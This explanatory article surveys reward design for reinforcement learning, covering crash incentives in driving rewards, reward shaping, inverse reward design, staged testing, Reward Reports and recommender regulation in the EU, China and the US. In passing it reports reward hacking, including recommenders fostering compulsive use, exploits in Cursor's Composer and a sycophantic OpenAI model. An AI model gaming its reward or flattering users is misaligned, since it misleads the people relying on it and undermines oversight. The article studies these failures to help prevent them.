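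Knox and colleagues could calculate these scores for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and in seven the crash scored higher than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the papers was about a racing game, where crashes matter less, and all of them described research projects rather than products.

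One objection is that a huge penalty for crashing can teach an inexperienced agent never to move, because it crashes too often for driving to be worthwhile. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties as hints about how to drive. The hints are usually sensible on an ordinary road, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One team reported that its cars took poor lines through bends because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

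Some methods of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. The best known, from 1999, adds this to the reward at each step:

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ is the designer's estimate of how promising a situation is, such as how close the car is to its destination. With γ = 1, a car that drives in a circle gains no net bonus. A bonus for each metre of progress, with no matching penalty for moving away, would reward it for every lap. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

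### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Trial and error can catch obvious loopholes, but the reward may end up suited to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, and so use the reward in conditions they never tested. They accept trial and error when designers adjust hints that are kept separate from the true reward, or when the policy's behaviour changes designers' minds about what counts as success.

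In 2021, Knox and his colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Two years later, Serena Booth, Knox and others published *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also observed experts designing rewards and again found evidence of overfitting.

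The experts also made the mistake of scoring each situation by how good it looked on its own. The algorithm maximises the sum of the scores, so scores that each look reasonable can together specify the wrong task. The study used a small grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat, and the true goal is to minimise the time it spends hungry.

Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for each step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −0.5 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards appear to rank the states correctly, but an agent that never eats can still earn more than one that does. Over 200 steps, an agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns 100 points. An agent that walks between food and water earns 80 points if it is fed for 80 steps, only hungry for 60, and both hungry and thirsty for 60.

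### Treating the written reward as evidence

Checks like these catch only the problems that somebody thinks to look for, as with the unit tests for cooling models. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to handle situations that the designer did not foresee. The system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In simplified form:

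P(intention | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intention, training situations) × P(intention)

Suppose a delivery company's engineers write a reward that subtracts one point for each minute a van drives. None of the training roads floods, so the reward has no term for water. The system initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the engineers don't mind the van driving through a flood, or they would count it as a loss of 100 points.

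On dry roads, the written reward leads to good driving whichever intention the engineers had. They were therefore equally likely to write it in either case, and the probabilities stay at 50%. Later, the van has to choose between a flooded route that takes 10 minutes and a dry one that takes 15.

| How the system reads the reward | Flooded route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | −10 | −15 |
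| With a 50% chance that the engineers object to floods | −60 | −15 |
| With a 1% chance that they object | −11 | −15 |

The van drives through the flood under the literal reading and avoids it under the second. The last row would apply if the training roads had included floods and the engineers had still left water out of the reward. If engineers who don't mind floods are 99 times as likely to leave water out as engineers who do mind them, the chance that these engineers mind falls to 1%.

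Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system plan in a risk-averse way, giving the worse possibilities more weight than averaging would. In their experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. The method still depends on which intentions the system considers, and a cautious system surrounded by unfamiliar things might refuse to do anything. Gilbert and colleagues object in their white paper that such methods don't go far enough, because people affected by a system may dispute the designer's choices. For example, a van that correctly infers what the delivery company wants could still annoy people on the street.

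*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) chooses test situations that are likely to reveal flaws in the reward before release. It reports that this method led to better rewards than testing in random situations or in the ones that looked hardest. One revealing test was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, where the self-driving car crashed. Software simulated the designer in these experiments, and a real designer would probably give less consistent answers.

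Designers can also compare a reward directly with people's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely the reward's ranking of patterns of behaviour matches people's, but warns that the measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### From logged data to long-term holdouts

Engineers can test a trained policy in several stages before releasing it to all users. Reweighting old logs to estimate the policy's performance puts no users at risk, but the estimate is less reliable for actions the old policy rarely took, and it relies on the same reward used in training. If the hypothetical video app's reward counted only minutes watched that day, even an accurate estimate would favour the cliffhanger policy.

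The next step is often to run the policy on live data without acting on its choices, which engineers call shadow mode. This reveals missing sensor readings, software errors and absurd recommendations, but not what the recommendations would have caused. If the old controller runs two chillers while the new one recommends one, the temperature readings come from a plant with two chillers running. An hour with one chiller might have put the plant in a condition that the shadow test never reached.

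In a staged release, a small share of users or places gets the new policy first. This limits the damage from a bad policy but makes rare harms harder to notice. If a policy seriously harms one user in 20,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 people, there is about a 61% chance that it harms nobody in that stage. Some effects also appear only at full scale. For example, video makers have little reason to change their work for a recommender that reaches 1% of viewers.

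Detecting slow changes requires a longer test, such as a long-term holdout, in which a company keeps a random group of users on an old version for months while everyone else gets each new release. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and each of 40 releases lowers that share by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting the effect of one release would take about 13 million survey answers in each group, while detecting the 2-point gap after all 40 would take about 8,000.

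The holdout group can still be affected by the new releases. If the releases lead video makers to produce more clickbait, people on the old version see it too, and the comparison understates the harm. Surveys also miss dissatisfied users who have left, unless the company follows up with everyone it originally assigned to the test. None of these tests can detect a change in an outcome that nobody records, which is how OpenAI could launch a flattering model after good test results. Anomaly detectors and continuous monitoring like Cursor's can add some protection after launch.

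### Four design choices and their risks

Most companies keep the results of such tests to themselves. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report, a public document that would record what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and what happened after release. They based the report on four design choices, each paired with a risk.

| Design choice | Risk | Example |
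|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow, in which information crosses between roles that people keep separate | A recommender with a longer horizon learns what keeps both viewers and video makers on a platform |
| What earns reward | Reward hacking | A recommender encourages compulsive use |
| What the system can observe and do | Regulatory capture, in which public bodies adapt to the system's simplified view | A city redesigns its streets to suit one company's sensors |
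| How many learning systems interact | Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once others respond to it | Trading algorithms react to one another and cause a crash |

The last example happened in 2010, when a "flash crash" briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market. The street example is hypothetical, but Gilbert and colleagues criticise Tesla for relying only on cameras in its Autopilot software without documenting how this affected following distances, safety or liability.

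The pairs are useful prompts, but they are too simple to explain what causes each risk. Goodhart's law doesn't require several learning systems, because people respond to measures too, as with the famous faces on video thumbnails. A short horizon can also lead to reward hacking, as with clickbait.

The white paper recommends that designers remove one term of the reward at a time and record how the policy changes, which helps to show whether a single metric dominates. They should also record the objectives they rejected. Where several learning systems interact, designers should show that losses in one part cannot spread beyond a set limit.

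### What goes into a Reward Report

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections.

| Section | Questions it covers |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how can people contact them? |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal, which metrics are in the reward, and how has it failed before? |
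| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and how can they contest its decisions? |
| Implementation | How did designers set the reward's weights, and how do they collect data and retrain? |
| Evaluation | What did tests find, and how well do they predict behaviour in use? |
| System maintenance | When will the operator review the report, and what has changed? |

The second section also lists *oversight metrics*, which the operator watches but leaves out of the reward. For the video app, this could be the share of users who say their time was well spent. A designer who includes such a metric must explain why it matters and why the system isn't trained on it.

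A model card describes a trained model and its recommended uses, and a datasheet describes a dataset. The newer Reward Report covers one particular deployment and starts before release. The system's operator keeps a changelog, which should compare what designers expected from each update with what they later saw.

The operator sets a regular date for reviewing the report and lists events that require an earlier review. Such a *trigger* could be an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or an authorized group demanding an audit. Under the template, the operator chooses the triggers and decides which groups are authorized.

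### Three worked reports

The first worked example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's developers. Users reacted positively to about 4% of the largest version's replies and marked only 1.15% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues warn that people may react only to exceptionally good or bad replies, so the chatbot could be much worse than its feedback suggests.

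Much of the information was unavailable. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the chatbot, and its developers had not specified any event that would trigger a review. The entry on how the reward is measured is blank. One entry lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as performance metrics, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risks. Even outsiders in contact with the developers couldn't state clearly what the system was optimising.

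The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, is much more complete. The site uses a retrained supervised model, and Gilbert and colleagues treat its ranking score as a reward:

0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1. A film with a rating rank of 0.90 and a popularity rank of 0.20 scores 0.83. A film with ranks of 0.85 and 0.90 scores 0.855, so it comes first despite its lower predicted rating. The changelog covers 1997 to 2015. According to the report, version 4.0 added popularity to the formula after evidence that the mixture improved user satisfaction.

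The report says that nobody had observed reward hacking on MovieLens. But it also says that the site records when people enter a rating rather than when they watched the film, which limits its ability to detect the effects of its own recommendations. The lack of observed reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

The third report describes a hypothetical traffic controller at a motorway exit in California, which advises connected cars on speed and lane changes. Its reward at each step is

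25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the average speed in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between each controlled car and the one in front. A crash ends the simulation and forfeits the remaining reward.

Because the formula is published, readers can apply Knox and colleagues' checks to it. If ten controlled cars cut their gaps from one second to half a second and average speed rises from 20 to 21, the reward gains 1 point for speed and loses 0.5 for the gaps. Following more closely therefore scores higher unless it leads to a crash. According to the report, stakeholders agreed on these parameters, but they may not have seen this trade-off.

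The invented changelog then covers six months of the controller's use. In February 2021, its operators have it plan for 800 metres of road instead of 500, because it performs worse than it did in simulation. On 1 April, officials report that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone, because accidents and driver complaints have not increased. In May they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, but make no changes. On 12 June they hold an emergency meeting because residents of a nearby town are complaining about diesel traffic on their streets, and they set up a task force.

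In this story, the report helps officials trace the complaints to the controller, but they record the fault for ten weeks without fixing it.

### Adoption and objections

There is no public evidence that a commercial operator has adopted Reward Reports or changed its reward because of one. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection and invite contributions, but researchers wrote the worked examples to demonstrate the format. OpenAI's account of sycophancy and Cursor's account of reward exploits include some of the information a Reward Report would, but each company chose when to publish and what to leave out.

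The amount of work involved in reviews is one obstacle. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out about 200 versions of Composer in the six weeks between the hypothetical traffic controller's reviews. A company could record changes to the reward automatically, but someone would still have to investigate how those changes affected users.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a report with the exact weights would help competitors and anyone gaming the system. A company could give the full report to a regulator and publish a summary, but outside researchers would lose much of the detail they need. Companies also have a legal reason to write less. The white paper suggests that people harmed by a system could use its Reward Report in court, for instance to show that the operator should have foreseen the harm. A company's lawyers might therefore advise its engineers not to list known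 failures.

The diesel example also illustrates the objection that paperwork doesn't give anyone the power to change a reward. Gilbert and colleagues proposed connecting the reports to existing American law. Antitrust cases could deal with companies that gain control of a market or a road network, liability cases with harmful behaviour a system learns, and administrative law with effects on the wider world. Courts or agencies would still have to be willing to act on the reports.

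### What European law requires

No major law in the EU, China or the United States prescribes a general reward function for recommenders or industrial controllers. Some laws require operators to describe what their systems optimise, and others prohibit certain results or restrict the data a system can use.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, including the most important criteria and why some count more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users must also assess serious risks every year, such as harm to minors or to people's well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover the design of their recommenders. These large platforms must also pay for independent audits and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

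A platform can probably satisfy the first duty by listing signals such as likes and viewing history, without publishing their weights. Regulators can ask for much more, including an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the social network X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it.

Enforcement has so far dealt more with the design of apps than with rewards. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. Meta can keep the same ranking objective for users who don't choose that feed. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers'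 access to data.

A case against TikTok concerns the reward more directly. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the app's design was addictive, citing its infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. TikTok could contest the finding, which did not itself oblige the company to change its system. If the Commission confirmed the finding, TikTok might have to change what its recommender optimises, although it could also try limits on use or interface changes.

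The EU's AI Act does not class ordinary recommenders as high-risk, although the European Parliament had proposed including those of the largest platforms. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Showing that a recommender had violated this ban would be difficult, for the same reasons that researchers struggle to measure how recommenders change users' preferences.

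High-risk uses include safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that saves energy in a data centre may fall outside this category if it does not also protect people or equipment. Systems that allocate work based on a person's behaviour or traits are also high-risk, and these could include some dispatch algorithms.

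For these systems, the Act addresses the reward only through documentation. The technical documentation must state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explain important design choices and trade-offs. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also address the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

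The EU's Platform Work Directive separately protects workers dispatched by platforms. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Companies will have to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one counts, and must not use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

### China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They prohibit models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion must register them with the government. A company could break the rule on addiction with a reward based only on watch time, because the rule covers the model's effect on users.

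The same rules require companies that dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest when designing algorithms for orders, working hours and penalties. In guidance from July 2021, the government had already told food delivery companies not to use an algorithm's strictest result as the standard for couriers. It recommended relaxing delivery deadlines and using a middle value instead, although rushed deliveries can shorten that value too. This guidance comes closest to regulating an objective directly, because it covers how companies set a target for their systems.

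In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against several algorithmic practices, including feeds that keep showing people similar material and delivery deadlines so short that couriers break traffic laws. Such a campaign can produce quick changes, but outsiders have little way to check whether companies changed their rewards or only their public commitments.

American law has concentrated on feeds for children. California's law on addictive feeds restricts personalised recommendations for minors unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block those restrictions. They apply to a feed's use of personal data, so a company could comply by no longer using that data and still reward its system for watch time.

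The First Amendment is an obstacle to broader rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ranking of posts under its own content standards as protected speech. The majority did not decide how this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, a description that fits a recommender trained purely on engagement.
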